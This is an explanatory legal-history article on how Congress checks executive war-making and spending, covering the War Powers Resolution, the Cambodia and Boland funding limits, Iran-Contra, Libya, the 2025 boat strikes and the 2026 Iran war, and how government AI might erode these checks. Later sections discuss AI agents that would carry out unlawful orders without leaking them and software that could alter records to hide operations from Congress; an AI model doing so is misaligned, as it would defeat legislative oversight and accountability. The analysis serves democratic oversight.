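# Legislative control over AI capabilities held by the executive branch

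## What war powers and control of spending are meant to do

Legislative control over executive AI means the laws and votes by which an elected legislature decides which AI systems its government may have and what officials may do with them. In the United States, the legislature is Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate. The executive branch includes the president, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the civilian departments. Only a small part of the relevant law mentions AI. Most of it is much older and concerns soldiers and money, which every executive has needed in order to act. Legal scholars have not settled how well that older law restrains a government that can hand work to software.

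### Who declares, who pays, who commands

The US Constitution splits the power to make war. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and support armies, to maintain a navy and to make rules for the forces. Article II makes the president commander in chief. The president therefore directs an army that only Congress can create and pay for. Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep an army has to return to Congress for money.

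The power over money has two parts. Congress may tax and spend for the common defense and general welfare, and under the Appropriations Clause money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) treats the second part as arguably the more basic. The US Constitution gives only Congress access to the public purse, though it could have let the legislature and the executive each keep one, much as English kings once spent hereditary revenues with little interference from Parliament. Even when using a power that comes directly from the Constitution, the president cannot draw on the Treasury without an appropriation (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending*, 2025).

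Stiff mentions France as a contrast. The Estates General, the kingdom's assembly, had granted the kings permanent sources of revenue, and the Bourbons then ruled from 1614 to 1789 without convening it. A king with enough income of his own had no reason to call the assembly, so its members had no chance to bargain with him.

### The War Powers Resolution, step by step

In response to the Vietnam War, Congress tried to recover its say over the use of force by passing the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) over President Nixon's veto. Despite its name, the Resolution is a binding statute, and Congress has never amended its text.

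The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. Within 48 hours of acting without a declaration of war, the president must also send a written report if US forces do any of the following:

- enter hostilities, or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent;
- enter foreign territory, airspace or waters while equipped for combat, other than for supply, repair or training;
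- substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country.

The report must give the circumstances of the action, the legal authority for it, and its expected scope and length. Updates must follow at least every six months.

Only the first kind of report, the one about hostilities, starts the sixty-day limit. The president must end the use of force within sixty days unless Congress declares war, authorizes the action, extends the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. The president can take up to thirty more days by certifying in writing that the troops need them to withdraw safely. This limit matters because the president must stop if Congress does nothing, so opponents of a war do not have to win a vote to end it.

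The War Powers Resolution also says that nobody may infer permission for hostilities from a treaty or a spending law unless Congress states in it that it intends to give such permission, so a president cannot argue that lawmakers approved a war by paying for it. The Resolution grants the president no new authority. Under its text, a president may start hostilities only after a declaration of war, with specific statutory authority, or in an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) points out that this text is hard to reconcile with some people's reading of the sixty days as a free period for any war a president likes.

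The weak point is the word "hostilities", which Congress left undefined. In the House report on the original measure, the word covered confrontations in which no shots had been fired but there was a "clear and present danger of armed conflict". That explanation is not in the statute, and later presidents have argued for much narrower meanings in Libya and elsewhere. Presidents have also been careful about citing the clause that starts the sixty days. Only one of the 160 reports they submitted from 1975 through March 2015 did so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015). That report concerned the *Mayaguez* seizure of 1975, and the fighting was already over when it arrived. Leaving out the clause does not legally stop the clock, since the sixty days also run from the date a report was due. In practice, though, it leaves no agreed starting date, so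 Congress has to argue for one.

### What *Chadha* did to the removal vote

The Resolution gave Congress a second way to end a war. At any time during unauthorized hostilities abroad, Congress could order the forces out by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass by simple majority and which does not go to the president. To speed passage, the Resolution limited committee consideration to fifteen days and required a floor vote within three days after that.

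An immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983), put this in doubt. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and in 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The statute then let either chamber of Congress cancel such a suspension by its own resolution. In December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without debate or a recorded vote, on a text that members had not seen in print. The Supreme Court struck down the clause that allowed this. It reasoned that the House had in effect made law, which Congress can do only by passing a text in both chambers and presenting it to the president. The president may veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

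A concurrent resolution does not go to the president. Justice Lewis Powell noted in his concurring opinion, held at the Reagan Library, that statutes with such legislative vetoes ranged from reorganization bills to the War Powers Resolution itself. Congress responded to the ruling in 1983 with a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which do go to the president, but the procedure applies only in the Senate. In the House, the majority's leaders can still keep a joint resolution off the floor. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, gives the conventional view that the War Powers Resolution's original removal clause is probably unconstitutional. If so, the president and 34 of the 100 senators can now keep a war going, whereas in 1973 a bare majority of each chamber was enough to end one.

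The advocacy group Demand Progress disputes this in *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*, arguing that *Chadha* concerned power that Congress had delegated and then tried to take back without passing a new law. On this argument, a president never had the power to start an unauthorized war, so a vote to withdraw forces only enforces a limit already in the Constitution. The argument is serious, and no court has ruled on the clause. But courts have mostly declined to decide war powers disputes, so presidents who reject the argument have faced little risk of a court ruling against them.

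In 2026, Congress completed a concurrent resolution under the clause for the first time. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on February 28, and on June 3 the House voted 215 to 208 to direct the president to withdraw forces. The Senate agreed on June 23 by 50 to 48, as ABC7 Chicago reported in *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). The White House said the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

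The executive branch's legal case for acting alone relies on the claim that Congress has long acquiesced in presidential uses of force. In *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026), Anderson argues that a formal objection from both chambers weakens that claim and may make judges more willing to hear a challenge. But an objection does not bring the forces home, and Anderson writes that there is no straightforward way to end the conflict, even after the Democrats' large victory in the November 2026 elections.

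Anderson's earlier article gives an example of what can work when Congress cannot override a veto. During President Trump's first term, majorities in both chambers opposed American involvement in the war in Yemen but could not override his veto. Some of the same lawmakers later wrote limits on certain activities into the annual defense bill, and Trump accepted them because he needed the funding and legal authorities in the bill.

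### How Congress controls spending

A federal program normally rests on two kinds of law. An authorization permits an activity and sets its terms. An appropriation provides the money, and a law counts as an appropriation only if it states that it makes one. The yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is an authorization, so it sets policy and permits spending but does not provide the money.

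An agency may not spend more than Congress appropriates, use one year's money for another year's needs, or spend it on anything outside the appropriation's stated purpose. If Congress provides a single sum for several permitted uses and adds no further restriction, the agency chooses among them, and the Supreme Court has held that judges may not review that choice under the general law on agency decisions. An agency can therefore often buy software from a broad account for operations or information technology without asking Congress for anything new.

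Lawmakers who want to forbid a particular activity can add a funding limit, often called a rider, to a spending law, which bars the use of that law's money for the activity. The Constitution limits what riders can do. The Supreme Court refused to enforce one that stopped the salaries of specific employees whom a congressional committee had judged subversive, because it punished them without a trial. According to Stiff, executive branch lawyers also examine riders and sometimes conclude that one exceeds Congress's power and does not bind the executive branch.

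Reprogramming is the movement of money within an agency's budget. Agencies seek the consent of the relevant congressional committees for movements above set sums, both by custom and under the terms of spending laws. *Chadha* held that a single chamber cannot veto executive action, and a committee is only part of a chamber. The Congressional Research Service therefore concludes that Congress likely cannot make committee approval a legal condition for using money it has already appropriated. Congress can, however, require agencies to notify the committees. Agencies give weight to a committee's opinion because they will need its help with next year's budget.

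Two general statutes address overspending and the refusal to spend. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit or spend more than Congress has provided, or to break a cap or condition on the money. Congress adopted such controls after agencies had used up their funds early, forcing lawmakers to supply more. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to withhold money. He may ask Congress to cancel money for good and may hold it back for 45 days of session while lawmakers consider the request. He may also delay spending within the fiscal year, but only on grounds that a statute allows, which do not include policy disagreement. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, judges whether a delay is lawful. Litigants have fought bitterly since 2025 over how far these rules bind presidents.

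Two details of the impoundment rules matter more once software can replace staff. One lawful ground for holding money back is a saving from "greater efficiency of operations". The Comptroller General has also found that certain workforce cuts were not in themselves impoundments, where the agency had shown no intent to withhold the money. An agency that used AI to do the work of departed employees might fall under both.

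### What sets a check in motion

A trigger is the event that makes a legal check apply. Until it occurs, the executive has no obligation to Congress under that check, however large the consequences of its actions.

| Check | Trigger | People or money |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour report and sixty-day limit | US armed forces enter hostilities | People |
| Two-year limit on army funds | An appropriation runs out | Money |
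| Antideficiency Act | An official commits more than the law provides, or breaks a condition on it | Money |
| Funding limit | An official spends on the forbidden purpose | Money |
| Reprogramming rules | An agency moves more than a set sum | Money |
| Impoundment Control Act | An agency holds back money it should spend | Money |

The wording of the War Powers Resolution ties war closely to soldiers. The reports it requires concern "United States Armed Forces" and, in one case, their numbers. Its thirty-day extension exists for the troops' safety. It counts forces as introduced when members of the services accompany a foreign army into combat. The executive branch's test for when a president needs a vote also focuses on soldiers. It looks for long and substantial engagements, typically with "exposure of U.S. military personnel to significant risk". A campaign with unmanned systems can be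 destructive and still score low on that test.

Control of spending can give Congress a say even when the war powers fail to. The administration started the Iran war without a vote, but by June the Pentagon was asking Congress for about $80 billion, mostly to replace munitions and other supplies, which gave lawmakers another chance to set terms.

Cheap technology weakens some spending controls more than others. A rule about moving large sums has no effect on an activity that costs little. A funding limit applies from the first dollar, so it covers cheap activities too, but Congress has to know about the activity and describe it in advance.

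### The hypothesis about AI

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a University of Minnesota law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, supplies one half of the hypothesis, that AI removes the human limits on presidential power. Rozenshtein argues that this power has grown with technology since Lincoln's telegraph, but was always limited because investigators and prosecutors were scarce, officials could stall, and one person could not supervise nearly three million employees. In his view, AI can detect violations in bulk, apply a president's preferences to decisions the president has never heard of, and complete a cyber operation before anyone in Congress learns of it. One of his examples is Project Maven, a Pentagon video-analysis program in which, he says, 20 people now do what once took 2,000.

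In *AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect further advances in AI to strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy intervenes. AI agents could take over many tasks of civil servants and soldiers, and by default would neither resist an unlawful order nor leak it. They also suspect that existing checks rest on assumptions about technology that AI will overturn. For war and spending, this would mean that if a president can do more with the people and funds already at hand, fewer of his actions will trigger the rules that give Congress a chance to refuse. This hypothesis depends on how much staff and money government AI actually saves, which is a separate empirical question.

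There is a reasonable case for not worrying, and the same scholars make part of it. O'Keefe and colleagues write that an executive with more AI is "not, to be clear, inherently problematic", since the present bureaucracy is inefficient and there are real benefits in letting an elected president carry out his program. Rozenshtein says that government should use AI, for faster service, better compliance and less bias. Slow offices and short staffing may also never have been legitimate checks, since Congress did not enact them, and an agency that processes benefit claims in a day instead of a month has not evaded anyone's control. This is a good objection to general alarm about capable government. It has much less force where Congress did enact the check, as with the sixty-day limit, and a change in method lets the executive do the same thing without the vote. Congress could then write a new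 trigger that does not depend on people or money. Rozenshtein suggests requiring congressional authorization before agencies deploy highly capable systems, though a president could veto that bill too.

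## Funding cut-offs in Cambodia and Nicaragua

A funding limit restricts only the activity and money that Congress specifies. During the Cold War, Congress imposed such limits on two presidents who wanted to keep fighting. Richard Nixon obeyed a 1973 ban on spending for combat in Indochina, but from 1984 to 1986 Ronald Reagan's staff evaded a ban on supporting rebels in Nicaragua.

### The limit on ground troops

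On April 30, 1970, during the Vietnam War, Nixon sent ground forces into eastern Cambodia. In response, Senators John Sherman Cooper and Frank Church proposed an amendment to a bill on arms sales. Their first version would have barred spending after July 1 on keeping US forces in Cambodia, training Cambodian troops or "any combat activity in direct support of Cambodian forces". The Senate adopted it 58 to 37 and the House shelved it 237 to 153, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations* (2007).

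Congress put a narrower version in a foreign aid act, which the Senate passed in its final form by 41 to 20 and the House by voice vote. Nixon signed it on January 5, 1971. This Cooper-Church limit barred the use of money from that or any other act to "finance the introduction of United States ground combat troops ..." or to pay for American advisers to Cambodian forces, but it no longer included the clause on combat support. The provision opened with a statement that it was in line with the president's own stated intention, and the troops had in fact left Cambodia by June 30, 1970. Congress had therefore banned a use of ground troops that Nixon had already ended, and the bombing continued.

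The Senate had used the same formula in December 1969, when it voted 73 to 17 to ban money for ground combat troops in Laos or Thailand (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Deschler's Precedents*). When South Vietnam's army invaded Laos in February 1971, American helicopters and bombers supported it, but American ground troops stayed out. These limits probably did keep American infantry out of Cambodia and Laos, but the United States still took part in both wars.

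### The vote to stop the bombing

The administration had defended the bombing of Cambodia as protection for American soldiers in Vietnam, but the parties signed a cease-fire on January 27, 1973, and the last American troops had left by March 29. American planes still kept bombing the Khmer Rouge, the communist insurgents fighting Cambodia's government. Secretary of State William Rogers now justified the bombing by citing Article 20 of the cease-fire agreement, which required foreign troops to leave Cambodia and Laos. Goldstein (2007) points out in *Assuming Responsibility*, a history of the fight in the Senate, that neither the Senate nor Congress as a whole had approved the agreement, so a president who could enforce it by war would be able to give himself the authority to fight.

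The bombing of Cambodia cost more than the Pentagon had planned, which gave Congress an opening. The administration asked for about $500 million in extra authority to transfer funds between defense accounts, partly to cover raids already flown between January and March. Secretary of Defense Elliot Richardson told senators that the bombing could continue even if they refused.

On May 10 the House struck out the transfer authority by 219 to 188. It then voted 224 to 172 to bar the use of any money in the bill for combat in Cambodia, but the Pentagon could still pay for the raids from money that Congress had provided in earlier years. Senator Thomas Eagleton, a Missouri Democrat, extended the ban to that money by adding the words "or heretofore appropriated under any other act". The Senate Appropriations Committee accepted the addition by 24 to 0, conservatives included, and the full Senate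 by 63 to 19 on May 31. It was the first time either chamber had voted for a complete cut-off of combat funds in Southeast Asia. The House agreed on June 25 by 235 to 172, and a motion to delay the cut-off until September then failed on a tie, 204 to 204.

The bill that reached Nixon would have immediately ended all spending, from existing or new appropriations, that supported combat by US forces in or over Cambodia or Laos. He vetoed it on June 27. In *Veto of the Supplemental Appropriations Bill* (1973), he argued that an immediate halt would remove the communists' reason to negotiate and damage America's credibility far beyond Indochina. He also warned that nine agencies would soon lose the authority to pay their staff, including the Social Security Administration, which served 25 million people. The House vote to override the veto won a clear majority but fell 35 votes short of two-thirds.

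### The August 15 compromise

Eagleton and his allies had meanwhile been attaching the text of his amendment to two bills that the government could hardly do without. On June 26, the day before the veto, the House added it to a bill to keep agencies running in the new fiscal year, and on June 27 the Senate added it to a bill to raise the federal debt limit. The White House began to bargain, and on June 28 Nixon's counselor Melvin Laird told House leaders that the president would sign a cut-off that took effect on August 15.

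The Senate debated the offer for a day, and opponents of the war split over it. Eagleton asked Senator J. William Fulbright, who presented the compromise, whether it would permit bombing for another 45 days. Fulbright answered that Nixon had the power to bomb, though not the right, and that no one had the votes to stop him sooner. Eagleton replied that Congress could not approve an illegal war for "just a little while". Walter Mondale opposed the deal, arguing that Congress did not need two-thirds of each chamber to stop the bombing. It could decline to pass the spending bill or raise the debt limit, which would leave Nixon nothing to veto. John Pastore objected that disabled veterans would then go without care, but Eagleton expected Nixon to sign before that happened. The Senate accepted the compromise by 64 to 26.

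Nixon signed the cut-off on July 1 in two laws. The main provision barred using money from that or earlier laws, from August 15, 1973, to "finance directly or indirectly combat activities by United States military forces" anywhere in Cambodia, Laos or the two Vietnams, including attacks from the air or from ships off the coast. The ban covered more territory than Eagleton's version and started later. It did not cover money that Congress would provide in future, because House and Senate negotiators had removed the word "hereafter". A State Department law of October 18 put the word back and barred spending on "hostilities" in the same countries unless Congress specifically authorized it.

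The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had received assurances that the bombing would not intensify before the delayed deadline, but Goldstein writes that Nixon escalated it. According to SCOTUSblog, the White House treated the deadline as implied permission to bomb until then, as Eagleton had feared. The War Powers Resolution, passed that November, included its rule against inferring permission for war from a spending law.

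Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several Air Force officers sued to stop the bombing before the deadline. Judge Orrin Judd in Brooklyn ruled the bombing unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his order. On August 1, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holtzman v. Schlesinger* (1973), Justice Thurgood Marshall declined to restore the order and left the question to the ordinary appeals. Justice William O. Douglas restored it a few days later, but his colleagues overruled him by telephone within hours. The appeals panel then held, two to one, that the dispute was for Congress to settle. The lawyer who argued the case recalls in Just Security's *No, the Defense Department Did Not "Ignore" a Judicial Order* that the Pentagon had prepared instructions to suspend the raids if the order reached it.

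The lawsuit failed to stop the bombing, but the funding limit ended it on August 15. Nixon had promised on August 3 to respect the deadline, while blaming Congress for weakening his position. On the day the bombing ended, he again voiced his displeasure and promised Cambodia all the aid the law still allowed, according to The Summer Daily's *Final bombers cross skies over Cambodia* (1973). Defying the limit would have been difficult. The Watergate scandal had pulled his approval down to the low or middle forties, and an April poll had found 57 percent of Americans opposed to the bombing. A bombing campaign is also hard to hide, and it requires fuel, bombs and crews, all of which cost appropriated money.

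Congress used the same method in Somalia twenty years later. After eighteen American soldiers died in the battle of Mogadishu in October 1993, a defense spending law allowed money for US military operations there only until March 31, 1994, with exceptions for guarding American diplomats and citizens and advising the United Nations commander. President Clinton could have more time only if he asked for it and Congress agreed. The Senate adopted the deadline by 76 to 23. Clinton had already set the same date himself, so the law did not test whether he would obey a deadline he opposed. In *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (2007), the Congressional Research Service judges such limits far more effective than the War Powers Resolution, which Congress had never used successfully to force a withdrawal.

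### Three Boland amendments

In 1981, the Reagan administration began secretly supporting the Contras, armed groups fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Congress limited funding for that support through a series of measures named after Representative Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee.

| Signed | Money covered | What Congress barred | What remained possible |
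|---|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | That law's funds for the CIA and the Defense Department | Military support "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua" | Support for any other declared purpose |
| December 1983 | Funds of the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies "involved in intelligence activities" | Spending more than $24 million on military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua | Spending up to the cap |
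| October 1984 | The same agencies' funds | All spending with the purpose or effect of supporting such operations, "directly or indirectly" | Money from outside the government, spent by officials who did not count as part of an intelligence agency |

The House passed the first limit by 411 to 0, but it changed little because it depended on the purpose of the spending, which the executive could describe for itself. The administration said it aimed to stop weapons from flowing through Nicaragua to guerrillas in El Salvador, not to topple the Sandinistas. The second limit capped the amount of funding instead. The third reduced that amount to zero, after Congress learned in the spring of 1984 that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbors. Boland told the House that the third limit allowed no exceptions.

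The 1984 law still let the president spend $14 million on the Contras after February 28, 1985, if he reported on the need and both chambers passed a joint resolution approving the spending. Reagan asked for approval, but the House refused in April 1985. In August Congress allowed $27 million in humanitarian aid but kept the ban on military support.

Agencies already had ways to stretch such limits, and *Reviving the Power of the Purse* (Neumeister, 2018) gives two examples. The Defense Department passed equipment to the CIA for the Contras after a Boland amendment had barred funding. The administration also used reprogrammed money to build bases in Honduras that benefited the Contras, without authorization for the construction. Unlike the White House scheme, which mostly used money that Congress had never provided, both methods drew on resources that Congress had provided for other purposes.

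### How White House staff paid for the war

When the CIA's money ran low in 1984, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, turned to foreign governments. Saudi Arabia was by far the largest donor, and Taiwan also gave. The House and Senate committees that investigated the affair reported in November 1987 that the president, his advisers and their staff had raised $34 million from other countries between June 1984 and early 1986. Private American donors added $2.7 million, some of them after White House briefings and a photograph with the president.

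Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy office, ran the supply operation. Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and his business partner Albert Hakim built the organization that carried it out, which they called the Enterprise. It had aircraft, an airstrip, a ship and Swiss bank accounts. The Enterprise also made money from the administration's secret missile sales to Iran, which were partly meant to win the release of American hostages in Lebanon. It charged the Iranians far more than it paid the Pentagon. The committees put the profit at $16.1 million, of which about $3.8 million went to the Contras. In all, the Enterprise took in nearly $48 million, including some of the donated money, and spent $16.5 million to buy and deliver arms for the Contras.

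The limit covered funds available to agencies involved in intelligence. The legal defense was that foreign gifts were not such funds and that the NSC staff was not an intelligence agency. The lawyer for a small White House oversight board endorsed the claim about the NSC staff in a 1985 opinion, which the administration did not share with Congress. The investigating committees' majority rejected both claims, arguing that North drew a government salary, that he and his colleagues were directing a covert operation, and that the profit on government missiles belonged to the Treasury. The last point has support in federal law, which generally requires agencies to deposit the money they receive in the Treasury. The committees' Republican minority answered that Congress could not stop a president from discussing the Contras with foreign governments.

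Newspapers described North's role in the summer of 1985, and House committees asked about it. McFarlane assured them in writing that the staff was obeying the law, and in August 1986 North told members of the House Intelligence Committee much the same in person. The committee took no further action.

Outsiders exposed the scheme. On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons to the Contras and captured the only survivor, an American named Eugene Hasenfus, who told them about the operation. On November 3, a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran. Later that month, Justice Department lawyers searching North's files found a memo about using proceeds from the sales for the Contras, although North and his secretary had been shredding papers. Attorney General Edwin Meese announced the discovery on November 25. By then Congress had reversed its policy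 by approving $100 million for the Contras, most of it military aid.

The Boland amendments carried no criminal penalty of their own, and the prosecutions dealt mainly with lying and concealment. Independent counsel Lawrence Walsh also charged North with conspiring to defraud the government by running the secret war. The trial judge refused to dismiss that charge, but it never reached a jury because the administration would not release the classified evidence. Walsh charged fourteen people, eleven of whom were convicted. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and of John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, because testimony they had given Congress under a promise of immunity might have influenced witnesses. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others, including former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had not yet stood trial.

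In a 1989 spending act, Congress also barred using the act's foreign aid to pay other governments for doing what American law forbids the United States to do. A 1991 act tightened the rules on the written findings presidents must sign for covert action. These findings must now state whether outsiders will help pay for the action.

### When a funding limit binds a president

Presidents of both parties have claimed that they may ignore funding limits that intrude on their constitutional powers, while members of Congress tend to describe their control of money as complete. Price rejects both positions in *Funding Restrictions and Separation of Powers* (2018). He sorts presidential powers by whether the president could use them if Congress funded only the president's salary.

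A president can veto a bill, pardon a prisoner or dismiss an official without resources from Congress. Price calls such powers resource-independent and includes supervisory command of the military among them. Several of them exist to check Congress, so Congress may not take them back by attaching conditions to money, and a president may disregard such conditions. The powers to wage war and enforce the law are resource-dependent. A president has them only as far as Congress supplies the soldiers, investigators and equipment, and Congress may attach nearly any condition to those resources. It could deny money for strikes on a named country, or for any use of nuclear weapons without its prior approval.

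Two harder areas are the staff who help a president use his own powers, such as lawyers who review pardons, and diplomacy, which costs a great deal in practice but which presidents have long controlled. Price proposes a test against manipulation for both. Under this test, Congress may decide in broad terms what advisers and diplomats work on, but it may not fund them only on condition that they reach a particular result, or cut the president off from the officials best placed to advise him on a narrow question.

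On this account, the Cambodia cut-off was plainly binding because dropping bombs depends on resources. The ban on arming the Contras was plainly binding too. The Republican minority's argument about talking to foreign governments has some force, since asking a king for help is diplomacy and falls in Price's hard category. But the argument covers only the request. Buying rifles, hiring pilots and flying weapons into Nicaragua are uses of force, not diplomacy, even when someone else pays for them.

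Price's distinction between the two kinds of power is persuasive for war, because the Constitution makes the president depend on Congress for an army. It is less persuasive elsewhere, and Price acknowledges that the framers had no clear view of how far funding limits could bind a president. Enforcement is the larger difficulty, because a president's own lawyers usually decide whether a limit is valid. In 2009, for example, the Justice Department concluded that the State Department could disregard a limit on certain diplomatic activities. Neumeister proposes that Congress sue over such violations, and argues that even a losing suit would signal that lawmakers meant what they wrote. The Cambodia litigation suggests that such suits would struggle, although Holtzman sued as a single member and a whole chamber would be in a stronger legal position.

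Under Price's theory, Congress could also deny money for autonomous weapons or for software that selects people for prosecution, because both serve powers that depend on resources. A rider on AI tools that help a president decide on pardons or vetoes would be a hard case, because those powers do not depend on resources. A power that does should not be reclassified just because AI makes it cheaper to exercise, since a system that replaces a thousand investigators still runs on computers and contracts that somebody has to pay for.

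### The same limits with AI and unmanned aircraft

The Cooper-Church limit failed in 1971 because it banned ground troops but not aircraft. It would fail today for the same reason, whether a pilot or a computer flew the aircraft. Lawmakers have kept writing similar limits. In 1994 Congress followed its Somalia deadline with a ban on the "continuous presence in Somalia of United States military personnel", which drones flown from another country would not breach. In 1999, during the air war over Kosovo, the House voted 249 to 180 to require authorization before money went to "ground elements" in Yugoslavia, but the bill never became law.

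The August 1973 text applies better to autonomous systems. "Combat activities by United States military forces" should cover an autonomous aircraft that a military unit launches, but it is less clear that the phrase would cover one operated by the CIA or a contractor. Congress dealt with part of that problem later in 1973, when a foreign aid act barred money for any American "military or paramilitary operations" in or over Cambodia, Laos or Vietnam, wording that applies regardless of who or what does the fighting.

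The bombing of Cambodia became vulnerable to a cut-off in 1973, when it exceeded its budget and the Pentagon had to ask Congress for more money. According to Neumeister, Congress fixed the number of soldiers and their daily rations in the wars of 1789 to 1791, but it now provides defense money in broad lump sums. Those sums could cover a campaign by cheap unmanned systems, so the Pentagon would not need to make a similar request. Congress could still vote on a cut-off without one. Eagleton's language was attached to a bill to keep agencies open and another on the national debt, and neither bill depended on what the raids cost.

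Congress must also know about the activity. The United States secretly bombed Cambodia in 1969 and 1970 while the Air Force falsified the records. Lawmakers learned the full story only in July 1973, after Hal Knight, a major who had destroyed some of the real records, wrote to a senator. If software had altered the records, there might have been no one like Knight to report it.

The Nicaragua operation needed many more people: pilots, loaders, bankers, arms dealers, donors, foreign officials and North's secretary. It better supports the argument by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents will not leak by default. Software could do much of the planning, bookkeeping and correspondence, and if the cargo plane had been unmanned, the Sandinistas would have recovered wreckage and weapons but would not have captured Hasenfus. Other parts of the scheme would still have involved people whom the White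 House did not control. A magazine in Beirut revealed the arms sales, and no AI system in Washington could have prevented that.

The operation ran for about two years, and most of the people who knew about it kept quiet or lied when Congress asked, so their number was not much of a safeguard at the time. Some of the best evidence came from backup copies of messages that North had deleted from the NSC's electronic mail system. Investigators used them to reconstruct what he and Poindexter had written to each other. An operation run by AI agents could leave a far fuller record of instructions and payments, if the law required officials to keep it and gave Congress a right to read it.

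## The sixty-day limit in Libya, the 2025 boat strikes and the 2026 Iran war

Congress stopped the bombing of Cambodia in 1973 only after months of votes, using two bills that the government could hardly do without. The sixty-day limit, enacted that November, should have made it easier to end such operations. But it applies only while American forces are in "hostilities", which the law does not define. Barack Obama in 2011 and Donald Trump in 2025 and 2026 continued military operations past the deadline by arguing that the operations were not hostilities, or no longer were.

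### Two readings of "hostilities"

When drafting the War Powers Resolution, the House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it considered "hostilities" somewhat broader. The committee's 1973 report counted even a dangerous confrontation without gunfire as hostilities.

In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser sent Congress a much narrower working definition. Hostilities meant that US units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units, and imminent hostilities meant "a serious risk from hostile fire to the safety of United States forces". A tense naval standoff is enough to start the sixty days on the committee's reading, but on the department's it is enough only if the two sides exchange fire or US forces are at serious risk from it.

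*What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (Just Security, 2026) gives the committee's reading more weight because Congress passed the law over a veto, and the narrower reading came later from the executive branch, which had tried to block the law. This is persuasive as legislative history, but the article concedes that Congress's position would be much stronger if it had put the definition in the statute.

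For a long time, presidents made limited use of the narrow reading. They reported strikes that put Americans at almost no risk, including Bill Clinton's cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama's strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen in 2016 and Trump's strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Each operation ended almost at once, so nobody had to decide whether it could have continued past sixty days.

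### Libya, 2011

In March 2011, the United States joined a NATO bombing campaign in Libya to enforce a United Nations resolution protecting civilians. Obama reported the operation to Congress, and the sixty-day limit passed in May while American aircraft were still flying missions.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions usually settle legal questions for the executive branch, did not accept that the operation had stopped being hostilities. Obama adopted the opposite view, which rested on a combination of four factors:

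- The mission was limited, with American forces in a "supporting role" for NATO.
- American forces had little exposure to harm, partly because there were no ground troops.
- The risk of escalation was low, again because there were no ground troops.
- The means were limited to suppressing air defenses as needed and to some strikes by Predator drones on particular targets.

The administration did not claim that any one of these would have been enough. The State Department's legal adviser also told Congress that the administration was not challenging the Resolution's constitutional validity.

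Lawmakers of both parties objected. House Speaker John Boehner, a Republican, wrote to Obama that the president would be breaking the law unless he obtained authorization or withdrew. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by the Democrat John Kerry, approved legislation declaring that the operations were hostilities under the Resolution. These included intelligence and logistical support for NATO as well as "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles". This is the plainest statement by a congressional body that drone strikes count as hostilities, but the bill did not become law. The campaign ended in late October, after more than seven months.

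### The boat strikes, 2025

On September 2, 2025, the Trump administration began killing people it accused of smuggling drugs by boat, first in the Caribbean and later in the Pacific too. Trump reported the first strike to Congress on September 4, so the sixty days expired on November 3. By November 2 the administration had announced 15 strikes that killed 65 people, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*.

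As the deadline approached, the head of OLC reportedly told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. Explaining this position, an unnamed senior official told the Washington Post that even at its broadest, the law applied to "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". The official said the strikes were conducted largely by unmanned aircraft launched from naval vessels too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. The strikes were still going on in May 2026.

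Just Security raises several objections. The September 4 report made sense only as a report of hostilities, because the strikes did not fit either of the law's other reporting requirements, which concern forces equipped for combat in foreign countries. The administration also claimed to be in an armed conflict with the smugglers, and the House committee had chosen the word "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict". The Resolution was also partly a reaction to the bombing of Cambodia, so its drafters are very unlikely to have meant to exempt air strikes.

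The Cambodia example is a good answer to the argument that bombing in general is exempt, but a weaker answer to the official's claim, because the planes over Cambodia had American crews. The drafters did not consider a campaign in which nobody on the American side could be hurt. The conflict with the September report is more damaging, because the administration treated the same kind of strike on the same kind of target as hostilities in September but not in November.

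The Libya argument was also more demanding, because Obama's lawyers relied on a limited mission, limited means and a low risk of escalation as well as safe crews. The claim about the boats requires only safe crews, a condition that any weapon with enough range can meet, however many people it kills. The claim could also weaken the special procedures that let members of Congress force a vote on withdrawal, because those too refer to forces in "hostilities". If a resolution passed, a president could reply that there were no hostilities to withdraw from.

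### The May 1 letter on Iran

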